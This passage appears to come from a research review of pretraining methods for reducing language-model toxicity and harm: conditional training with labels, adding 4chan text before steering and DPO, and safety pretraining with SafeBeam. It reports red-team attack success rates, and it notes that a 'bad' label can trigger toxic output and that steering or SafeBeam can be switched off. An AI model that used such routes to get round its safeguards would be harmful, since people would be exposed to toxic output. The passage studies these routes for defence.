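On personal information, conditional training therefore looks safer than ordinary pretraining when scores are averaged over prompts, but less safe on the worst prompt. This reversal may not be real, since each worst-prompt figure comes from a single prompt and has no noise estimate. The code figures are even weaker evidence, because the scorer also counted violations in the adversary's own prompt.

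The adversary's prompts to the conditionally trained model also always came after the "good" label, with the "bad" label blocked. A real attacker might not face this restriction.

### Feedback throughout training or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues then compared conditional pretraining with the more usual approach of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. They took models that were 50 or 90 percent of the way through ordinary pretraining and trained them with the feedback objectives for the remaining tokens (1.66 billion or roughly 330 million, respectively), so all the models saw about the same amount of text.

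On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The fine-tuned models also did worse on the other two tasks and were easier to attack. On personal information, the adversary needed ten rounds to do as much damage to the conditionally pretrained model as it did to a fine-tuned one in one round.

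The LessWrong post *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which has the same title as the paper, proposes a "Fresh Start Hypothesis" that learning good behavior is easier than forgetting bad behavior. The researchers say they have no strong evidence for it. The model with feedback throughout may have done better simply because it had more feedback, not because the feedback came earlier. It saw twice as many labeled tokens as one of the fine-tuned models and ten times as many as the other.

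Because they started late, the fine-tuned models also had to learn two new label tokens during fine-tuning. They were noticeably worse in both behavior and ability for about the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did not match supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison provides little evidence about the methods that developers now use for assistants.

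A fairer test of timing gives two models the same amount of feedback, one in the first half of training and the other in the second. Korbak and colleagues ran this test for toxicity, but they show the result only as a plot in an appendix and do not discuss it. This experiment is also their only test of how ordinary training affects a conditionally pretrained model.

### What survives fine-tuning

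Saying that the effects of feedback "persist" can mean that early feedback works better than late feedback, or that the effects survive later training on something else. The main experiments support the first claim, with the caveat about the amount of feedback. For the second, the researchers tested whether abilities survive, but not whether preferences do.

The researchers fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with three random restarts each. Among the toxicity models, the average score was 72.1 for ordinary pretraining, 71.4 for conditional training, 71.0 for filtering and 58.2 for reward-weighted regression. Among the personal-information models, conditional training scored 72.5 and ordinary pretraining 72.1. Conditional training therefore reduced these abilities little or not at all. But for GLUE the researchers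 replaced the part of the model that predicts tokens with a classifier, so the fine-tuned models produced no text to check for toxicity or personal information.

The experiment doesn't measure alignability either, because the researchers did not give the ordinary and the conditionally pretrained models the same alignment training. The researchers suggest in the LessWrong post that conditional training could reduce the amount of reinforcement learning an assistant needs. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) similarly describes pretraining with feedback as a starting point for later fine-tuning. The 2023 experiments don't test either idea, though both are reasonable.

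*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to measure this kind of persistence. It concerns two stages of post-training and defines the persistence of safety as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means that later helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. Safety training persisted through helpfulness training. When helpfulness training came first, the final model was much like one trained only on safety, so training on something first does not guarantee that it lasts. The same calculation would work for conditional pretraining followed by instruction tuning. Later experiments with text about AI systems similarly compared models before and after post-training.

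### Safe only with the right label

Conditional training does not remove the model's ability to write toxic text. In Korbak's notation, the model with the "good" label approximates

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

where p(x) is the distribution of internet text. The label selects the acceptable part of that distribution, and the model still contains the rest. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one of the researchers confirmed that the models tend to write toxic text after the "bad" label. The threshold was strict, so only about the safest 5 percent of sentences got the "good" label, and much of the "bad" text was harmless.

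By a rough calculation, a model that chose its own labels would be about as toxic as an ordinary model, because it would pick "bad" most of the time. Suppose 5 percent of the text is "good" and has a toxicity score of 0.0011, and the whole corpus scores 0.0141, like the ordinary model's output. The other 95 percent must then score about 0.0148. The calculation assumes that the model reproduces the corpus accurately, and it ignores the difference between single sentences and longer samples.

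*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes the results as lower toxicity "even in unconditional generation", but those samples began with the "good" label, which is easy to overlook. A developer who compares base models by raw sampling could therefore get very different safety scores for the same checkpoint, depending on the label. It is also unclear which behavior an assistant would start from if its instruction tuning used neither label.

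Commenters on the LessWrong post worried that someone could deliberately use the "bad" label. One proposed deleting it from the model's vocabulary before release, and the researcher who replied suggested also blocking the matching direction in the model's activations. These steps would make the toxic behavior harder to trigger, but the model would still have learned from the toxic text.

### Labels in larger models

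In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested labels on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They split the corpus into 2,000-token passages and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. Their MEDA method puts "toxicity: 0.5" in front of passages that score 0.5 or above, and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of those below 0.1. INST uses a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods leave most passages unlabeled, about 79 percent with MEDA and 65 percent with INST, so the models also learn to work without a label.

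The researchers compared these methods with a filter that replaced the most toxic 4 percent of passages with non-toxic ones. The table shows toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts for models trained on 150 million passages.

| Training method and prompt | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| Filtering | 30% | 31% | 28% |
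| MEDA, no label in prompt | 31% | 34% | not tested |
| INST, no label in prompt | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| MEDA, non-toxic label in prompt | 17% | 16% | not tested |
| INST, non-toxic label in prompt | 14% | 14% | 11% |

The filtered model is the safest at every size when the prompt has no label, but the INST model is much safer than the filtered one when the label is added. Both tests use the same openings, number of samples and grader, so a few words at the start of the prompt are enough to reverse the ranking. With about 100,000 openings, even the 2-point gap at 8.3 billion parameters is too large to come from the choice of openings. Each result comes from one training run, but when the prompt had no label, filtering also beat both methods in the two smaller models' shorter runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

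Labeling more of the least toxic passages helped. When the researchers labeled 90 percent of them, the figure for the 357-million-parameter INST model with a label in the prompt was 14 percent, compared with 25 percent when they labeled only 11 percent. Labels did not make the largest model worse at recognizing offensive text. Given 32 worked examples, it scored 61.7 with INST, 61.0 with filtering and 54.7 with ordinary pretraining, where 50 is chance.

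The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filtered model, because the researchers never instructed it to be non-toxic. Such a prompt may help even a model trained without labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 2025 paper on using web addresses as labels, repeats Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test with 1.6-billion-parameter models. Starting samples with Wikipedia's address made even an ordinary model less toxic, and the effect was larger in a model that had seen each document's web domain during pretraining.

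That model trained with web domain labels for the first 90 percent of its 160 billion tokens and without them for the rest. The labels therefore still controlled the model's output after 16 billion tokens of unlabeled training. The experiment did not include post-training, so the labels' effect on later instruction tuning is unknown.

The final unlabeled stage raised the model's average score on ten ability tests given without labels. The model with that stage averaged 56.7, compared with 50.3 for a model that saw labels throughout pretraining and 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes synthetic experiments in which labels in pretraining helped only when later prompts were long enough to reveal the information the labels had carried. With short prompts, the labels could make performance worse.

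### Feedback without labels

A more recent method, self-improving pretraining, builds the preference into the continuation itself, so the user doesn't need to supply a label. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes splitting each document into a prefix and the next 128 tokens. An existing assistant model rewrites the continuation if it is unsafe but leaves the prefix unchanged, so the model in training still sees unsafe text and learns to continue it safely. Another project on rewriting harmful text also kept the labels, pairing harm tags with a decoding method that uses them.

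In the full method, a judge model also compares possible continuations, which can include the original text, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained. Training then favors the best one, either by imitating it or by using DPO with the worst as the rejected response.

Tan and colleagues first applied this to an already pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its average on five safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1 out of 100, while ordinary training on the same source of text lowered it to 75.5. Training the model only to imitate the rewrites raised the average to about 85. The evaluation used a different judge model from the one used in safety training, which reduces the circularity, but both judges were given the same safety question.

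When the team trained the same kind of model from scratch, the safety score rose from 85.2 with ordinary pretraining to 97.5 with the full method. Training on rewrites alone raised it to 96.7, which is nearly all of the gain. The judge mainly improved the quality of the text. In quality comparisons against the original Llama model on standard prefixes, the model with ordinary pretraining won 1.3 percent, the model trained on rewrites won 1.6 percent, and the model trained with the full method won 32.4 percent.

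The safety scores of such weak models are hard to interpret. The ordinary model trained from scratch scored higher on safety than the original Llama model, even though its writing was far worse. In another of the team's experiments, a model collapsed and produced meaningless strings of words and symbols, which were safe only because they had no content. The results for the existing Llama model are better evidence, since its safety and writing quality both improved.

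All of these safety scores come from pretrained models, before any instruction or safety training. Self-improving pretraining doesn't depend on a label and works in a model about 11 times the size of the one Korbak and colleagues used, but the scores don't show whether the safety gain would survive post-training.

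## Adding toxic text to pretraining: the 4chan experiment

Most of the experiments so far compared corpora before any post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues also compared them afterward. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hate speech, to a cleaned web corpus, then tested the models untreated, prompted, steered and fine-tuned. The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic. But under every treatment, a model trained with 10 percent 4chan text was less toxic than one trained with none. The advantage was large after DPO and small after SFT. With steering, after accounting for the damage it does to the model's language, the advantage depended on the test.

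### Six mixes of C4 and 4chan

The team trained Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model in the Allen Institute's series, from scratch on six data mixes, twice per mix with different seeds. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because C4 stayed constant, no model could do worse from seeing less clean text, but the models with more 4chan text also saw more text overall. Li and colleagues went as high as 25 percent to be sure of passing the best value, and they don't recommend that share.

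The extra text had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing scores 25 percent, checkpoints with equal token counts scored from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent with a 20 percent share. The average over eight other tests stayed at 51 or 52 percent. The base models became better at recognizing toxic ToxiGen statements as the 4chan share grew, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering out toxic text weakened this ability.

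### Features that share a direction

The proposed explanation starts from how a model stores information. At each layer, the activations for a token form a vector, and many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in that vector space. A model has to represent more properties than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, if the directions for toxicity and medical language lie close together, steering the activations away from toxicity also steers them away from medical language.

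Li and colleagues measure this overlap with the entanglement of a feature i:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the unit vector for feature i. A value of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another one. The absolute value makes exact opposites count as entangled, since moving along one always moves along the other. In two dimensions, three evenly spaced lines are 60 degrees apart, so each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines move together and the third stands at right angles to them, the third drops to 0 and the other two rise to 1. One feature can therefore become easier to steer at the expense of others.

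To see how data affects entanglement, the researchers trained a tiny transformer on three artificial sources, each cycling through the same four symbols in its own way. They treated each of the 12 resulting sequences as a feature. The model had only four dimensions for them, so overlap was unavoidable. For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for the most entangled feature:

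√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

Li and colleagues use 0.43 as a floor for average entanglement, and their trained models averaged around 0.8. When one source supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell toward the average of the other features. The researchers repeated each setting with ten seeds.

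Toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus like C4, so they infer by analogy that its direction probably overlaps with those of more common concepts. Training on more toxic text should then give toxicity a more distinct direction, which a developer could steer along with fewer side effects.

The toy model supports only part of this. Its curve levels off once the rare source catches up with the others, so it doesn't explain why steering got worse again in the real models when pretraining included too much toxic text. It also can't show whether toxicity in C4 is rare enough for the effect to matter.

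A study of factual knowledge offers some independent support. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, occurred together in three models' pretraining data. To test whether a linear map approximated the model's own computation, they used the map to edit the activations so that the model would give a different answer. The edits' success rate correlated with how often the pairs occurred together (r = 0.82). Edits worked almost every time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a model reached that count early or late in training.

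The correlation doesn't prove that frequency causes the linear structure, and Merullo and colleagues left non-factual concepts for later work. Their thresholds also count slightly against the entanglement explanation. Twenty billion tokens of C4 very probably contain far more than 4,000 insults, so if similar thresholds applied to toxicity, the clean corpus would already be enough for a model to represent toxicity linearly.

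### Linear probes in the real models

Li and colleagues looked for the effect in Olmo-1B by training a linear probe on each of its 384 attention heads, the units that combine information from earlier tokens. Each probe was trained to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. They used 8,960 statements with human labels and held out a fifth for testing. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher after pretraining with 25 percent 4chan text than with C4 alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the most accurate ones.

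As a second check, the researchers listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 11 toxic tokens for the model trained with 4chan text and 6 for the model trained without it. This is weak evidence because most of the tokens in both lists are word fragments or ordinary words.

The linear probes show that toxicity is somewhat easier to read from the activations of the model trained with 4chan text. They don't show that toxicity is less entangled in that model, because the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model, and a linear probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with others. The researchers also used the probes to compare C4 alone with the 25 percent mix, although steering worked best at 10 percent.

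### How the steering works

The steering method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author and was originally about truthfulness. On Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, it raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on each attention head and rank the heads by accuracy.
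2. Select the best heads and find a direction θ in each that separates the two kinds of text.
3. At every token the model generates, replace the output h of each selected head with h + ασθ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θ, and α is the steering strength. To reduce toxicity, θ must point from toxic toward harmless text. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong.

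Because σ comes from the model being steered, the same α can produce shifts of different sizes in different models. If 4chan text spreads a model's activations more widely along the toxicity direction, "weak" steering shifts them further. A fair comparison therefore also has to measure how much the steering degrades each model.

### The reversal

The researchers sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective to score the continuations from 0 to 100, with lower scores being safer. For prompting, they instructed the model to be respectful and unbiased and to avoid toxic content. For SFT they used general instruction and code datasets, and for DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

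| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw sampling) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on the clean corpus ranks as safer on both tests under raw sampling, but as less safe under every treatment. The model with 4chan text also improves more under each treatment. DPO lowers its ToxiGen score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3. Part of that difference comes from its higher starting score, but its final scores are also lower, so it does better on both parts of alignability.

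The SFT result is the least certain. If the scores are the percentage of prompts with a toxic continuation, the standard error of a difference on ToxiGen could be as large as 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. In that case, the 1.7-point gap is too small to establish a reversal by itself. But all four mixes with 5 to 20 percent 4chan text scored below the clean model after SFT on both tests, which makes a small real effect more likely, although all of these comparisons use the same clean model as the baseline.

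Welbl and colleagues' filtering results don't fit the pattern that less toxic text makes steering harder. Their strictly filtered model responded to steering about as well, in relative terms, as the one trained on full C4, and it stayed less toxic. The results may differ because they used another steering method, PPLM, or because ordinary C4 contains too little toxic text for its removal to change much.

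### Steering compared at equal loss

Strong steering damages a model's language. Li and colleagues tracked this with the next-token loss on ordinary web text.

| Steering | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 2.62 | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Weak | 2.63 | 2.65 | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
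| Medium | 2.72 | 2.85 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong | 2.88 | 3.23 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

At every steering strength, the model trained with 4chan text is less toxic on both tests. However, strong steering raises its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, rises by 84 percent for the 4chan model and 32 percent for the clean one. Comparing the two models at the same strength therefore overstates the advantage of the 4chan model.

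Comparing the two models at similar loss is fairer. The model trained with 4chan text has a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is clearly less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) and about equal on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3).

At lower loss, the model trained with 4chan text does better on both tests. With weak steering, it scores 16.3 on ToxiGen and 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.65. Linear interpolation between the clean model's weak and medium settings gives scores of about 34.5 and 23.8 at the same loss.

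This result only partly supports the entanglement explanation. A less entangled direction should allow more steering for the same damage, and on ToxiGen it does. But medium and strong steering raised the loss more in the model with 4chan text, either because the shifts were larger or because the direction still overlaps with a lot of ordinary language. Knowing the size of the shifts in each model would help to show which.

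DPO provides better evidence on RealToxicityPrompts because the two models have nearly the same loss after it, 2.71 for the clean model and 2.73 for the model with 4chan text. The clean model's toxicity score is 29.7, and the other model's is 13.0. With prompting, both models have a loss of 2.62, and the model with 4chan text is less toxic on both tests.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with the toxicity labels that Prabhumoye and colleagues had used in pretraining. The sentence-label version, INST, scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The model trained on 4chan text did better on all three measures with weak steering. But INST may be a weak baseline, because the labels barely reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, where Prabhumoye and colleagues had found large reductions.

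### More than 10 percent

The benefit peaks and then shrinks as the amount of toxic text grows. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell until the 4chan share of the pretraining data reached 10 percent and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Fine-tuning gave a similar curve with a slightly different low point.

| 4chan share | SFT, ToxiGen | SFT, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
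|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After both SFT and DPO, ToxiGen scores are lowest at 15 percent and RealToxicityPrompts scores are lowest at 10 percent, but the differences between these two mixes are tiny. The rise in scores between the 15 and 20 percent mixes is clearer after DPO, at 2 to 3 points on each test.

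The researchers chose the 10 percent model for their main comparison because it did best under steering on ToxiGen, one of the tests they then reported. This choice slightly favors that model, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since every mix with 4chan text beat the clean one after DPO. They note that the best share of 4chan text may depend on the size of the model and corpus, so developers should find it by experiment.

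### Why DPO might benefit

Part of the motivation for the experiment was evidence that alignment training leaves toxic abilities in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The average toxicity score on a set of difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the model's parameters hardly changed, and the vectors that promote toxic words remained. DPO made many small changes that together shifted the activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors. The researchers could easily reactivate the vectors and make the model toxic again.

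Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. In GPT-2 medium and three newer models, they set only the neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activation levels. This reproduced 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons, some lowering toxicity and others raising it. The two accounts agree that DPO redirects the model without deleting what it learned.

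If DPO works by shifting activations away from toxicity, a more distinct toxicity direction could make the method more effective. Neither study varied the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis.

DPO might help the clean model much more, and narrow its gap with the model trained with 4chan data, if the preference pairs targeted toxicity. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DPO reduced toxicity by roughly half or more in all four models, none of which had been given extra toxic text in pretraining. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the clean model's scores by only about 5 or 6 percent. Yang and colleagues used pairs that contrasted toxic and non-toxic text, while Li and colleagues used general-purpose pairs. This may explain some of the difference, though the studies also used different prompts and graders.

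The weaker effect of SFT fits later evidence from a larger model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) steered Olmo 3 7B toward unwanted traits after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness, while the effect for "evil" and sycophancy fell only after DPO. A developer who stops at SFT may therefore see little of the benefit that toxic pretraining text seems to bring.

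Gehman and colleagues asked in 2020 whether further training can ever make a language model forget toxic pretraining text, and the work on DPO suggests that it may not. Steering also has the drawback that anyone who can run an open-weight model can switch it off, and the model trained with 4chan text is then more toxic than the one trained without it. Li and colleagues did not test whether benign fine-tuning brings the toxicity back.

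### Harmful requests

The researchers also tested the models with adversarial prompts, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80 percent for the clean model and 82 percent for the model with 10 percent 4chan text. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46 and 38.5 percent, respectively.

With 200 requests, the 7.5-point gap between the steered models has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Strong steering also damages the second model's language more than any other setting does, and a model that writes less coherently may produce fewer usable harmful answers. The result shows that steering helps both models, but it is weak evidence that toxic pretraining text adds protection against harmful requests.

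### Other possible explanations

The mix with 10 percent 4chan text contained about 2 billion more tokens than C4 alone, so some of its advantage could come from more training. The equal-token check covered MMLU but not toxicity. The small difference in loss before treatment, 2.60 against 2.62, suggests that the extra text did not make the model better at ordinary language, but a toxicity comparison at equal token counts would test directly whether the extra training mattered.

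*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a control of this kind, but for removing toxic text rather than adding it, and it measures social bias. In its small pretraining corpus, 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the models' bias. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself made a difference in that study. The matching control for the 4chan experiment would add the same amount of harmless forum text to C4.

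Such a control would also help with a second problem, that 4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. The posts come from a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) describe in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. It covers a single board, "Politically Incorrect", from June 2016 to November 2019, and is full of slang, memes and arguments about politics and race. Li and colleagues treat it as almost completely toxic, but only 37 percent of the posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. C4 isn't completely clean either. Longpre and colleagues' filter removed 24 percent of it at the same threshold, although they scored whole documents, which are longer than posts.

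The model might therefore have learned to recognize 4chan as a source instead of forming a better concept of toxicity. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe how a model trained on two distinct sources has to infer from the context which one it is reading. For C4 and 4chan, their formula becomes

p(next token | context) = p(next token | context, C4) · p(C4 | context) + p(next token | context, 4chan) · p(4chan | context)

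A polite instruction could work partly by making 4chan a less likely source, much as a "good" label does in conditional training. If that were its only effect, the model should end up about as toxic as the clean one, but prompting took its toxicity score below the clean model's on both tests. Adding toxic text from many kinds of websites would show how much the distinctive source matters.

The source of the toxic text may also explain why the advantage under steering is larger on ToxiGen, since the hostility toward minority groups in that test is common on the "Politically Incorrect" board. In addition, the linear probes that Li and colleagues describe for Olmo-1B were trained on ToxiGen statements. If Li and colleagues steered along the directions those probes found, ToxiGen would measure how well steering works on text like the probes' training data.

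All of the toxicity scores come from Perspective, with no human ratings to check them. The researchers did not use Perspective to filter their corpus, so circularity is less of a problem than in the filtering experiments, but false positives could still account for much of the difference between very low scores.

Li and colleagues tested one model size and one toxic source, with two training runs per mix. That is too little evidence for a general conclusion about whether to filter toxic text, though they call their answer definitive. Their corpora are also less than half a percent the size of Olmo 3's, and a full-size corpus may contain enough toxic text without any being added. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering Olmo 3 toward "evil" already worked at full strength after about 12 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

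### Work since 2025

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment or directly rebutted it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites it as consistent with its own results, but those results concern text about misaligned AI rather than toxic text, so they are not a replication.

How useful the largest gains are in practice depends on how well steering works compared with other methods. Castillo and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. They instead make a model steerable during pretraining by describing the upcoming text with learned features and feeding these to the model through a separate channel that the text can't overwrite. Their 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to this control than comparable open models did to prompting or activation steering, and it was more resistant to adversarial input.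 Unlike adding 4chan text, this method needs a new architecture, but it doesn't require making the base model more toxic.

A change to the training loss might keep the benefit of toxic text without that drawback. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) leaves toxic passages in the model's input but does not train the model to predict the toxic tokens. The model still has to predict the harmless text that follows, which requires some understanding of what came before. The trained models recognized toxic content better without producing more of it. If better recognition is what makes toxicity easier to suppress, models trained this way should respond to steering and DPO as well as the ones trained on 4chan text, and look safer under raw sampling.

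## Rewriting harmful text, and when to start doing so

A developer can also rewrite harmful passages so that the model learns about a subject without learning to imitate the original text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined rewriting with example refusals and harm tags. Their model gave fewer harmful answers than one trained on ordinary web text, while only removing the harmful text seemed to make the model less safe. A follow-up experiment varied how far into pretraining the new material first appeared. The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated text from the finished model.

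### Scoring and rewriting the corpus

The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample and gave a short reason for each score. For the full corpus, the researchers took the higher of the scores from two cheaper classifiers: a prompted Qwen 2.5 7B model and a small text-embedding model fine-tuned on scored examples. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Small models can score harm poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team also tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, partly because of "potential radiation exposure".

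Text that scored 0 stayed unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, using 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture, and the racism behind it, to a child.

For text that scored 4 or 5, a language model wrote dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations for variety. They also had Llama turn the dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved, and they call these articles moral education.

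In the tagged version of the corpus, a harm tag also appears at random positions in unsafe passages, making up about 5 percent of the sequence. It never appears in safe text. The tags resemble the "bad" label in conditional training, but the developer checks during generation how much probability the model assigns to a harm tag, instead of starting the prompt with a "good" label.

### SafeBeam

The decoding method that does this is called SafeBeam. It modifies beam search, which keeps several partial answers (beams) at once and extends the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

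1. Extend each beam with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended beam y, compute p(harm tag | y), the probability that the next token would be the harm tag.
3. Discard the half of the extended beams with the highest tag probability.
4. From the rest, keep the k beams with the highest overall probability.

Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01. SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent. SafeBeam always drops half the candidates because its cutoff is relative, so it can't reject them all when all are harmful. It works only if the model can already continue the text more safely.

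### Results at three stages

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. The released version was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card (locuslab, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*). Maini and colleagues tested the base models with harmful requests reworded as text to complete. They then instruction-tuned every model on a mix that included safety data and tested it on four standard sets of harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on the math problems in GSM8K and tested it again. The table shows attack success rates.

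| Pretraining and decoding | Base model | After instruction tuning | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The models rank in the same order at every stage. But the test after instruction tuning is nearly useless for comparing them, because all three rates are close to zero. A developer who stopped there would conclude that the pretraining data hardly mattered.

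The researchers describe the increase after benign fine-tuning as marginal for their own models, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7 to 23.0 percent. Fine-tuning on math returned the standard model to 88 percent of its base rate and the safety-pretrained model to 80 percent, although these ratios are rough because the two stages use different prompts. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model's rate was 65 percent of the standard model's before instruction tuning and 59 percent after the math fine-tuning. Most of the final advantage was therefore already present in the base model, and safety pretraining did much less to make the later safety training last.

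SafeBeam accounts for almost half of the total reduction at the final stage. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch it off, as they can with activation steering.

### Training only on safe text

The team also added the parts of the method one at a time and measured attack success after benign fine-tuning, without SafeBeam. The ability score is the average of nine standard tests, of which TriviaQA most directly measures factual knowledge.

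| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average ability | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| + rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported | not reported |
| + moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Surprisingly, removing all text with any sign of harm raised the attack success rate by 5 points. Maini and colleagues explain that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. This fits the earlier finding that toxicity filters weaken a model's ability to recognize toxic text, but the evidence for the increase is thin because the researchers give no noise estimate for these rates. If separate training runs varied by 2 points, as in the capability tests of Magnusson and colleagues, the difference between two single runs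 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a 5-point gap could be due to chance.

The gains from adding material are more convincing. Rewritten text lowered the rate by 10.2 points, and refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5. The researchers credit moral education with the largest gain, but their chart shows a drop of only 2.1 points. The final rate is 23.0 percent in the chart and 20.0 percent in the text, but moral education produces the smallest of the three gains with either figure.

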